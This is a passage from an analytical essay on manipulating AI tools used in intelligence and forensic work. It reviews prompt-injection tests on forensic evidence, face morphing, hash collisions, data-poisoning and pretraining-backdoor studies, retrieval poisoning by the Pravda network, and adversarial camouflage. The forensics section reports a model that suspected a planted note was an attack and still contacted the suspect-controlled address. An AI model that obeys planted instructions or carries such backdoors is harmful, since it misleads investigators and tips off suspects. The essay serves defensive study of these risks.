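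The most systematic method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer developed. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and asks how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. People usually look only for evidence that fits the explanation they already favour. Heuer points out that such evidence may fit the alternatives just as well, in which case it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. He also cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of a full set of hypotheses, which is a good reason to put "the tool is compromised" on the list from the start.

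| Evidence | No bombers; detector correct | Bombers present; snow confused the detector | Bombers present; detector compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector counts zero bombers | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Fuel deliveries to the base have tripled | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| The detector labels every transport in the image correctly | Expected | Unlikely | Expected |
| A person opens the image and sees twelve bombers | Almost impossible | Expected | Expected |

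The zero count fits a compromised detector as well as it fits an empty apron. The fuel deliveries and the opened image are evidence against an empty apron, and the correctly labelled transports are evidence against snow. Compromise is therefore the best explanation in the table, but this doesn't prove that an adversary was involved. The evidence would look the same if the detector had a natural trojan that affects only this bomber. To distinguish the two, the analyst would need another row in the table, such as whether the bombers' owner had contributed photographs to the training set.

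If the agency concludes that the detector was compromised, deleting the bad counts won't be enough. In experiments Heuer cites, people kept false impressions of their own performance even after the experimenters admitted making up the results. Analysts who spent a year believing a base was quiet may go on believing it, so someone who hasn't followed the base should redo the old assessments from the original images.

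### Objections

One objection to this view is that a model has no motives or past to investigate. Officers vet an agent by looking at his debts, grievances, travel and contacts, and by asking why he is willing to talk. Questioning a model can't expose an intention to deceive, because the model has none. Defenders of the view can reply that the motive belongs to whoever altered the model, and that provenance records can document the model's history. Investigators can also test a model in ways they could never test an agent, such as copying it and asking the same question ten thousand times. This reply works well for a model from a known contractor, but less well for a language model trained on much of the public web, because nobody can vet everyone who wrote its training data.

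Another objection is that a compromised model can do damage on a larger scale than a doubled agent. A doubled agent spoils his own reports, and the service can compare them with other agents' reports. If a hundred offices use the same compromised model, it can give all of them the same wrong answer at once, and investigating one suspect at a time would be far too slow. Deception specialists can answer that this has happened with people too. In Heuer's wartime example, several of the Germans' agents were under British control, so agreement between them was worthless. Even so, the scale of the problem does call for a different remedy. The agency needs a list of every office that uses the model, a way to withdraw it quickly, and a replacement trained on different data, and network staff are better equipped to provide these than officers who run agents.

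The most worrying objection for an agency is that suspicion can do more damage than deception. Whaley found ten cases in which the intended victim of an attack obtained detailed plans beforehand. The victims believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five real sets. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack. The CIA had similar trouble over Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector. Heuer observes that once someone assumes deception, almost any evidence can seem to fit. Greater alertness may even help the deceiver, because analysts who distrust everything fall back on their preconceptions and tend to dismiss contradictory evidence.

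Heuer wants analysts to test hypotheses with and without assuming deception, and suggests a small counterdeception staff for questions too large for one person. When he wrote, American counterintelligence was confined to the departments that ran human sources, and the analytic offices had no equivalent.

The arithmetic can also help an analyst avoid excessive suspicion. At a 10 per cent chance of interference, the cargo tool's "yes" still has a ratio of 4.8, so she would be wrong to discard it. She should also write down beforehand what would lower her estimate of interference, so that a clean result counts in the tool's favour. For example, a detector that passed an independent test on the bomber would deserve more trust on that aircraft, though the test wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

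## What criminal and open-source investigators are concerned about

A detective examining a seized phone knows that the suspect wrote much of what is on it, perhaps expecting the police to read it, whereas an intelligence analyst has to work out whether an adversary has interfered with her material. Unlike most intelligence reports, the detective's findings can be challenged in court by a defence lawyer, who may be entitled to learn how the police reached them. Journalists and open-source researchers work from material that anyone can find, and they often publish their methods so that readers can check them, which also allows the people they investigate to study those methods.

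Few of these investigators could go back to reading everything themselves. *AI and policing* (2024), from the European Union's police agency, Europol, describes the 2020 operation against EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals. Investigators obtained more than 115 million conversations. An officer who read one a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need more than 650 years to finish.

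### Instructions hidden in case files

Prompt injection usually requires an attacker to get text in front of somebody else's model. In digital forensics, the examination of computers and phones for evidence, the police do this themselves when they run a suspect's files through a model. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that the suspect controls the evidence and the examiner must read it closely.

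They describe a "perception gap" between the examiner, the language model and the software that extracts data from a device. The table gives some of their examples, in which the model handles only text, the extraction software can't recognise words in pictures, and the examiner looks at documents as they appear on screen.

| Where the planted text is | Extraction software | Examiner | Language model |
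|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in a document | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| White text on a white PDF page | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| A photograph's embedded data, such as its location | Visible | Hidden | Visible if the software passes it on |
| Words inside a picture | Unreachable | Visible | Unreachable |

The cases in the second and third rows suit an attacker best, because the text reaches the model but the person who would recognise it as a trick doesn't see it.

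Breitinger and colleagues tested the idea on invented evidence, with a small language model connected to the forensic program Autopsy. One disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a planted note describing them as triceratopses. When the researchers asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. The connection passed every file to the model as text, so it could not view the photographs. When the researchers gave it a way to view them, it reported that the note contradicted the pictures. This fix worked for only one of the two models they tried.

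In another test, a planted note led the model to save a false warning on the examiner's computer that all the evidence was unreliable. In a third, a note led the model to contact an outside web address, which could have alerted a suspect that the police were examining his device. The model wrote in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it contacted the address anyway.

These results show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work. Each reported test was a single run. In wider trials, many attempts failed because the model never opened the note, and the attack worked less often on larger models. The researchers did not test the commercial products that police forces buy. In the rhino test, the model's answer also mentioned the note, so an attentive examiner would have had a reason to look at the pictures. The tests that affected the computer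 worked only because the researchers had let the model write files or use a network. Cutting the network connection would stop the message to the suspect, but Breitinger and colleagues note that such limits protect only the workstation and do not prevent manipulation of the conclusion.

A commercial product could be easier to attack in one respect, because its maker supplies the same built-in instructions to every customer. A suspect who obtained a copy could practice manipulating it, though he would still need to guess which product and version the police would use.

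Defences against planted instructions don't necessarily stop planted false information. In one study that Breitinger and colleagues cite, marking untrusted text so that a model could tell it from its user's instructions cut the attack success rate from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. But a forged chat log that gives a suspect an alibi contains no instruction for such a defence to catch. False information doesn't always mislead models, though. In another study they cite, planted comments claiming that code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

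The same problem could arise when one side in a lawsuit hands over 100,000 documents and the other side's lawyers ask a model to summarise them. A company that added hidden text after receiving a request for the documents would run a serious legal risk, since other copies may exist. A journalist with an anonymous leak has less protection, because she may not know who prepared the files or have another copy to compare them with.

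### Faces that match two people

A face morph blends photographs of two people into one image that resembles both. NIST warns that face recognition software can match such an image to either person, so each can assume the other's identity. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) explains how this defeats a passport check. In several countries, passport applicants supply their own photographs, so a wanted man can find an accomplice who looks roughly like him, morph their faces, and have the accomplice apply with the result. The passport is genuine, and both men can travel on it. Border records will list the wanted man's journeys under the accomplice's name, so an investigator who searches for the wanted man's name will not find them.

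Europol cites research in which even trained experts rarely detected more than 60 per cent of manipulated photographs. It thinks some morphed passports have circulated in recent years, but has no exact numbers.

In Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST's Mei Ngan presents results for five leading face recognition developers. Over the past seven years, their software has become much less likely to miss a true match, but its vulnerability to morphs, which blend two people's faces, has fallen little, if at all. This makes sense because the software has to accept the same person at different ages and in different light, and a morph contains real features of both people.

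Specialised morph detectors are more promising. Some examine a single photograph, while others compare it with a second one taken under supervision. Ngan and Grother (2025), in guidance for NIST, conclude that some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful, though they say that trusted photo capture would reduce the threat significantly. Applicants cannot submit a morph if officials take the picture. Testing continues as forgers' tools change. NIST has recently added morphs made with two newer image-generation methods, and its *FATE MORPH* page lists an updated report from January 2026 and a new test of software that tries to recover the two original faces from a morph.

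Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because morphs are presumably rare. Suppose 100 in a million passport applications contain a morph, and a detector catches 80 per cent of morphs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine photographs. It would flag 80 morphs and about 10,000 honest applicants, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. These rates are invented, but they show why a flag should lead to an interview or a new photograph before anyone makes an accusation.

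People also alter their faces to avoid a match or to pass as somebody else. Europol reports that custom silicone masks have fooled two-dimensional face recognition up to 57 per cent of the time in research. Printed photographs can succeed 96 per cent of the time or more against systems with no defence against them, and many consumer phones seem to lack one. A detective therefore can't assume that the owner of a phone was the person who unlocked it by face recognition. Europol stresses that most of these attacks are still at the laboratory stage, but some evasion has occurred in practice. In 2009, women whom Japan had deported tried to re-enter with altered or swapped fingerprints, which cost about $9,000 on the underground market.

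### Images that escape a database, or trigger it

Police and technology companies keep databases of hashes calculated from known child abuse images. Software can then find copies on a suspect's computer without an officer having to look at every picture again. An ordinary hash no longer matches once someone edits the file, so investigators also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. This tolerance also means that two different pictures might produce the same hash.

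People can cause false matches deliberately, as Apple found in 2021. The company announced that it would check photographs on iPhones against known abuse images before the photographs reached its cloud storage. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted a version of the hashing model from Apple's software and produced pairs of unrelated pictures with matching hashes. Apple said that the extracted version wasn't final, and that a second check and human reviewers would catch false matches. It abandoned the plan in 2022.

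Human review is a good defence against false matches, since an officer who opens a harmless picture will see that it is harmless. It does much less against evasion, because officers have no match to review. Breitinger and colleagues think a typical suspect doesn't know a model in enough detail to make it misread a picture through invisible changes. Apple's case suggests that this knowledge can leak when a company puts the model on its customers' phones. A suspect would also have to alter every picture successfully, because one match can be enough to start a search of the whole device.

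Forensic examiners keep lists of harmless files, such as parts of an operating system, so that they can skip them. If examiners use a language model, someone could also hide evidence by planting a false claim that it is on such a list. Breitinger and colleagues planted notes making this claim about the pictures in some unpublished variations on the rhino test. An examiner can defeat this trick by having ordinary software check the list directly.

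### Planted pages in open-source research

If a journalist asks an AI research tool who owns a shipping company, the tool may cite a false history, a fake trade directory and an invented interview, all published by the company. Europol suggests that police could reduce language models' errors by having them retrieve material from authoritative sources chosen in advance. That is sensible for a police manual, and an agency might close off the web, but the journalist needs pages that nobody has vetted, including those the company wrote about itself.

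Most of the evidence that planting material online works comes from chatbots that repeat it, as with the Pravda network, and less comes from investigations that it misled. Open-source researchers have a useful safeguard when they publish their links, because rivals, readers and the subject of the investigation can look for mistakes. But deceivers can also learn from publication whether they succeeded. A company that reads its invented history in a newspaper knows that the deception worked, feedback that India's planners never had before their nuclear tests.

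Researchers need to save a copy of each page when they find it, as well as publish the link, because pages can change or disappear. They also need to save the question they asked and the tool's answer, because the same question may retrieve different pages the next day.

### The Cellebrite flaw of 2021

Forensic examiners had a warning about hostile evidence before they used language models. Cellebrite sells software that police use to copy phones and turn their contents into searchable reports. After the company announced that it could extract data from the messaging app Signal, Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, examined the software and published his findings as moxie0 (2021) in *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective*.

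Cellebrite's software processes files that other people's apps created. Marlinspike found that a specially formatted file in any app could make the examiner's computer run whatever code the file's author wanted. One bundled component dated from 2012 and lacked more than 100 later security updates. He claimed that such code could alter the report on the phone being examined and every past and future report on the same machine, without causing suspicious timestamps or failed integrity checks. His video showed a harmless message, which proved that the code ran, but it didn't show anyone altering a report.

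Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2021) argued that the flaw undermined the whole purpose of these tools, which is to produce evidence that courts can rely on. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Cellebrite* (2021) quotes the journalist Lucas Ropek's report that, within about two weeks of the post, a Maryland defence lawyer had decided to challenge a conviction. The lawyer could question the evidence in the case without anyone having shown that a file had corrupted it.

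Cellebrite could correct this ordinary software flaw by updating old components and fixing the faulty code. A planted instruction for a language model needs no broken code, so no equivalent patch exists. Such an instruction is also much easier to write than Marlinspike's file. But his file could secretly change a report that the examiner had already checked, whereas a misled summary leaves the original evidence intact for somebody to read.

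### What police bodies say about attacks on their AI

Much official advice on police AI is about bias, privacy and criminals' own use of AI. A 2020 report by Europol, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the security firm Trend Micro focused mainly on criminal uses, but according to HSToday it also warned of threats targeting AI data sets.

The section on technical limitations in Europol's 2024 report lists poor data, incompatible systems, difficulty working at scale and the cost of maintenance, but no attacks. The report recommends a secure environment for language models that handle sensitive information. This would help keep case files confidential but wouldn't stop a model from following an instruction planted in one.

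The 2025 biometrics report is much more direct. Europol describes eight points at which someone could attack a recognition system, including malicious code in the matching software and tampering with the stored face or fingerprint data, but limits the report to attacks on the camera or sensor, such as masks and morphs. It acknowledges that police lack good statistics because they have no proper way to report these attacks, and recommends an international reporting scheme with common categories. That recommendation deserves priority because without such records Europol can't tell whether the attacks are rare or going unnoticed.

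INTERPOL and UNICRI published the *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* in 2023 to guide police forces in developing, buying and using AI. It treats robustness, safety and accuracy as part of minimising harm. Robustness can include resistance to attacks as well as accidents, but a police force still has to devise a test for it, such as planting a harmless instruction in a practice case and checking whether its software follows the instruction.

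### What the law asks for

Chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. Examiners usually calculate a hash of a seized device's contents and work on a copy, so they can later prove that the police didn't change anything. These steps don't protect against text that the suspect planted before being arrested, but they are still valuable because another examiner can return to the original and repeat the work without the AI model.

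American courts also require proof that evidence is what the party offering it claims. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can prove this for a machine's output by showing that the process produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. A model's summary can be authentic and still be wrong. The official memo the essay examines warns that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence.

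Under Rule 702, a human expert's testimony must rest on sufficient facts and sound methods, reliably applied to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, so that a party could not avoid Rule 702 by submitting the machine's conclusion directly. The version quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempts basic scientific instruments.

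The proposal has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) records that the committee reviewed it on 7 May 2026 and decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version would need more than three years to take effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on it for this autumn, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Some critics fear that it would encourage parties to submit AI evidence without an expert. In Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, law professor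 Andrea Roth replies that the existing rules already allow this.

Rule 707 would help only with outputs that a party offers in court. If a planted instruction makes a model leave an incriminating message out of its summary, nobody will offer the omission as evidence. A tool with high average accuracy could also pass a general test of its methods and still fail on a phone whose owner set out to fool it, so a judge would have to ask specifically whether the method worked reliably in that case.

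Disclosure rules help to expose some failures. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, American prosecutors must give the defence material evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors who relied on a faulty AI summary might miss such evidence, so the defence needs access to the underlying data. To challenge an AI finding, the defence may also need the model's version, its instructions and a log of what the model opened. Publishing these details would help future suspects prepare, so courts have a reason to restrict who sees them.

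The European Union's AI Act has the most specific requirement. It requires developers of high-risk systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their outputs, with measures against data poisoning and deceptive inputs where appropriate. High-risk uses include police systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. But the Act generally exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task, such as file indexing, search or translation, and don't profile people. A tool that sorts the contents of a seized phone might therefore be exempt, even though a suspect can plant text in everything it processes. The Act also excludes systems used solely for national security.

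These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date covers the listed high-risk uses, including policing.

### Probability and proof

An intelligence agency can act on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the earlier example of the cargo tool, a 10 per cent chance of interference left a 54 per cent probability that weapons parts were aboard. An analyst could report this as a roughly even chance, and a government might reasonably decide to watch the ship, but a prosecutor would have no case without other evidence.

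The higher standard protects innocent people from some corrupted outputs, but it helps guilty suspects who can cast doubt on sound evidence. The false warning that Breitinger and colleagues' model saved on the examiner's computer was an attack that could create such doubt. Police act on much weaker evidence early in an investigation. A false match could lead to a search or an arrest well before any trial, and many defendants plead guilty without one.

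In a trial, the defence has a strong reason to look for mistakes, whereas an intelligence report may never be read by anyone with such a reason. But the defence will look only for errors that hurt its client. If a hidden instruction has made the model leave an incriminating message out of the case file, the defendant's lawyers have no reason to look for it, so the police have to check for omissions themselves. They could have an officer read a random sample of the material that the model judged irrelevant.

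Whether investigators and agencies should spend much on such checks depends on how much effort manipulation takes and whether anyone has done it to a system that matters. It also depends on whether specialists can detect manipulation in a model or in the material the model processes and, if they can't, whether the person who relies on the output will notice that something is wrong. These questions are common to all the views described so far.

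## How hard manipulation is, and whether it has happened

To corrupt a model through its training data, an attacker has to get false material into the data, and the effect of that material has to last until somebody uses the finished model. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, so an alarming result on one is often weak evidence about the other. Attacks on the material a model retrieves or receives as input avoid both problems but have their own difficulties.

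### What $60 would have bought

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They counted how many images in ten collections were on domains that were for sale. These collections were open to split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys a lapsed domain and replaces the images it hosted.

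A buyer with $60 could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of any one of the ten collections, depending on the collection. The oldest were generally the most exposed because more of their addresses had lapsed. Three of the ten consist of faces labelled with people's names, the kind of data developers use to build face recognition.

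Earlier experiments had succeeded with about 0.01 per cent of the data, but in some of them the attacker could change the captions as well as the pictures. Someone who buys an expired domain can't change the captions. The price is also out of date, because six of the ten collections have since adopted the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. The researchers knew of no real attack on a collection of this kind.

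### The 250-document study

Language models learn from far more text than any attacker could write, but an attacker may need about the same number of poisoned documents to corrupt a large model as a small one. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to corrupt. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this in October 2025, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

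With 250 documents, models of all four sizes wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no protection. Its 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training data. (Banerjee and Aarne used a lower figure in their calculation about filters, but the difference is too small to affect their conclusion.)

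A hostile intelligence service would gain little from making a model produce gibberish, since the analyst would notice at once. Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and fine-tuned another to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. These are all simple, obvious changes in behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether subtler ones would need more poisoned documents. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, but they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

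Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting documents into the training data, not producing enough of them. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

### Getting a page into the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

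- 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 pages they sampled had comments.
- The software that extracts text from a page kept the planted comment 71.9 per cent of the time.
- 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters for length, language and quality.

The result is about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider practical for automated software. The estimate includes attempts on pages that have no comments, which a sensible attacker would skip. Without those, the same figures give about 6,000 pages. But the estimate doesn't fully account for moderators and anti-spam tools, which would block some posts.

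Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of web pages, then ran the copies through one publicly available set of filters. They posted nothing on live sites. AI companies' private filters may be stricter. They also found that text in online advertisements hardly ever reaches the data, so the choice of channel matters a great deal.

Graf and colleagues also warn that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the available text in a less common language. This matters for intelligence agencies because they have the fewest people who can check a machine's translation or summary of text in those languages.

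### Whether the effect lasts

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, survive the later stages that make the model helpful and safe. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data poisoned with one of four aims. Three of the attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, reveal a private prompt, or bypass its safety training. The fourth needed no trigger and gave the model a lasting preference for one product over another, or a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas.

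When the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, every effect except the evasion of safety training was still measurable afterwards. The false beliefs are the most relevant to intelligence work because they would affect everyone who asked about the subject. However, 0.1 per cent is a billion tokens in every trillion, far more than 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish could persist at 0.001 per cent.

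Later studies disagree about how well the effect lasts. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, this increased the share of comparisons that favoured the chosen company by 19 percentage points. After instruction tuning, in which the model learned to follow users' requests, the increase fell to 2.6 points. More of the effect lasted in their smallest model, where 7.4 of nearly 19 points remained.

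Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models that would later operate a computer, then gave the models three further rounds of clean training. When triggered, the backdoor made a model issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, 13 per cent of test prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries in a model of 0.6 billion parameters, rising to 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion. Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

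The 93 per cent figure is based on asking 32 times. An analyst usually asks a question once, so the rate for a single answer matters more to her, and it can't be higher. The trigger in that test was an ordinary piece of text in the user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task, the figure for the largest model fell to 10.5 per cent. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4 per cent in a single training run. The backdoor always produced the same command, and Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that a response that varies with the circumstances would last as well. An assistant would need to vary its response in this way to shade its estimates to suit each question.

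Timing might explain some of the disagreement. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' models, preference training made almost no difference. But both studies used safety examples for preference training, and they planted different behaviours. The backdoor that disappeared concerned whether to refuse harmful requests, which safety examples teach, while the one that survived concerned computer commands, which they hardly cover. Perhaps later training removes mainly the faults that its examples cover, although that wouldn't easily explain why the company preferences planted in Graf and colleagues' study faded. If this explanation is right, ordinary safety training would do little about a false belief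 that a particular airfield handles only cargo.

### From a false fact to a wrong briefing

A model can learn a falsehood without using it much. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on statements that gave some countries the wrong capital, with 1,000 statements for each. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time.

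They then had a simple program decide which of eight cities was a country's capital, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. Training a model on false information made the program pick the planted city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The program could correct one wrong answer, which partly explains why the effect was smaller than in the direct test. But in one of the models, answers to a single question also shifted much less than the direct test would suggest.

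The manipulation also caused errors that the attacker hadn't planted. One model's accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, but it chose the planted city only 10 points more often. A mixture of true and false answers could lead the program to a third city. An investigator who looked only for the attacker's preferred conclusion would miss those errors. Asking the model directly is also an unreliable check. In a test of the smallest model with half as many false statements, 63 decisions changed from the true capital to the planted one, and 26 of those involved facts that the model still got right when asked directly.

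Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 in 36 after neutral training and 3 in 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The claim was most common when the prompt requested a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine answers. The models often repeated the story without the false number.

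This experiment comes closest to what an adversary would want to do to an intelligence agency, but it is small, and the rate varied from 2 to 8 answers in 12 between training runs. The false posts made up 1.76 per cent of the text in that round of training. An outsider would struggle to reach that share of a commercial model's pretraining data. Reaching it is much more plausible when an agency fine-tunes a model on a few thousand local news stories and social media posts about one region, because a hostile government could have written many of them.

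### The Pravda network

Planting documents for a model to retrieve takes fewer resources than poisoning its training, and the main real-world case is the Pravda network. This network of about 150 websites republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, so the Project suspected that they were aimed at search engines and AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had told a meeting there that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. He was describing a general strategy, so his remark doesn't prove what the network's operators intended.

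In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, wording the question in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33 per cent of 450 answers, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no useful answer in the rest. In 56 answers, or about one in eight, they linked to the network's articles.

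Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published by the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. In 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references mostly appeared in answers about topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in good information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

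Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. NewsGuard started with falsehoods that it knew the network had promoted, and two-thirds of its questions either assumed the claim was true or asked for help in spreading it. It also counted every repetition, although a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from a Russian embassy or a social media post. An analyst who wants to know how often a neutral question gets a false answer should therefore pay more attention to the lower figures. NewsGuard's are more useful for estimating what happens when the user already half believes the claim. (It also sells data to AI companies, so it benefits from concern about the problem.)

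The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, published a broader test in October 2025 that put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. About 18 per cent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Wording again mattered, as the rate was just over 10 per cent for neutral questions and about a quarter for malicious ones. The study counted citations of Russian state media in general, so it can't be used to tell whether the Pravda network had become more or less effective since NewsGuard's audit.

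The explanation "gaps, not manipulation" is less reassuring for an intelligence agency than for the public. A propagandist can fill a gap on purpose, and intelligence questions often concern things that reliable outlets don't cover, like one ship's cargo or an obscure airfield. A dozen false articles about an air show at a remote base might have no competition, whereas a dozen about the war in Ukraine would have to compete with thousands of genuine ones. The attacker would still have to guess which obscure subject an analyst would ask about, unless the attacker was the one hiding something there.

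### Hiding aircraft from above

The airfield's owner could also change what the camera sees, without touching the agency's data. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020) by digitally adding patterned patches to aerial photographs of aircraft. They designed the patterns to defeat the detector they were testing. A patch that covered only a small part of an aircraft could stop the detector from finding it. The researchers considered patches a realistic alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to use on something as large as a bomber.

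Outdoor tests are harder. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patterns, put them on or around real cars and photographed the cars from above. The patterns made the detector considerably less effective. But the cameras were far lower than a satellite, and the researchers had full access to the detector. Even the best commercial satellite images show about 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so any finer detail in a pattern would be lost. Cloud, haze and shadows would also alter the colours.

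The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An attacker needs to know a great deal about the target system, and cheaper methods often work better. For example, an air force can put its bombers in a hangar, park them elsewhere when a satellite is due, or cover them with something crude.

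Russia may have tried the last of these. From 2023, satellite images showed bombers at Russian bases with car tyres laid over their wings. Many observers thought at first that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024, The War Zone reported that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had cited the tyres as an example of something that makes aircraft hard for many computer vision models to recognise. If the tyres were meant to confuse such models, the most likely target was the image-matching software that guides some missiles, not an intelligence agency's triage system.

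The tyres suggest that the academic tests set too high a standard for the attacker. A small or inconspicuous pattern has to be carefully designed, but an air force that doesn't mind its aircraft looking strange can cover most of the wing with tyres. It needs to know only that the detector was trained on pictures of aircraft without tyres.

### Insiders and suppliers

Insiders and suppliers don't need to plant anything in public. Experiments on insider and supplier attacks mostly measure how well the tampering works, because getting access depends on a company's hiring and security. Eclypsium's hardware attack likewise showed that tampering could change a model's answers, but it required access to the server.

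The best-known insider case involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, cites a Reuters article about an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a research project's training. It said that its commercial products were not affected and that online claims about the scale of the damage were exaggerated.

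The case shows that a junior employee can have enough access to do harm. It seems to have been sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, because the training went wrong and colleagues noticed. A spy in the same job would have wanted the training to appear to succeed, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the intern acted for a government or tried to make a model give particular answers.

### The record so far

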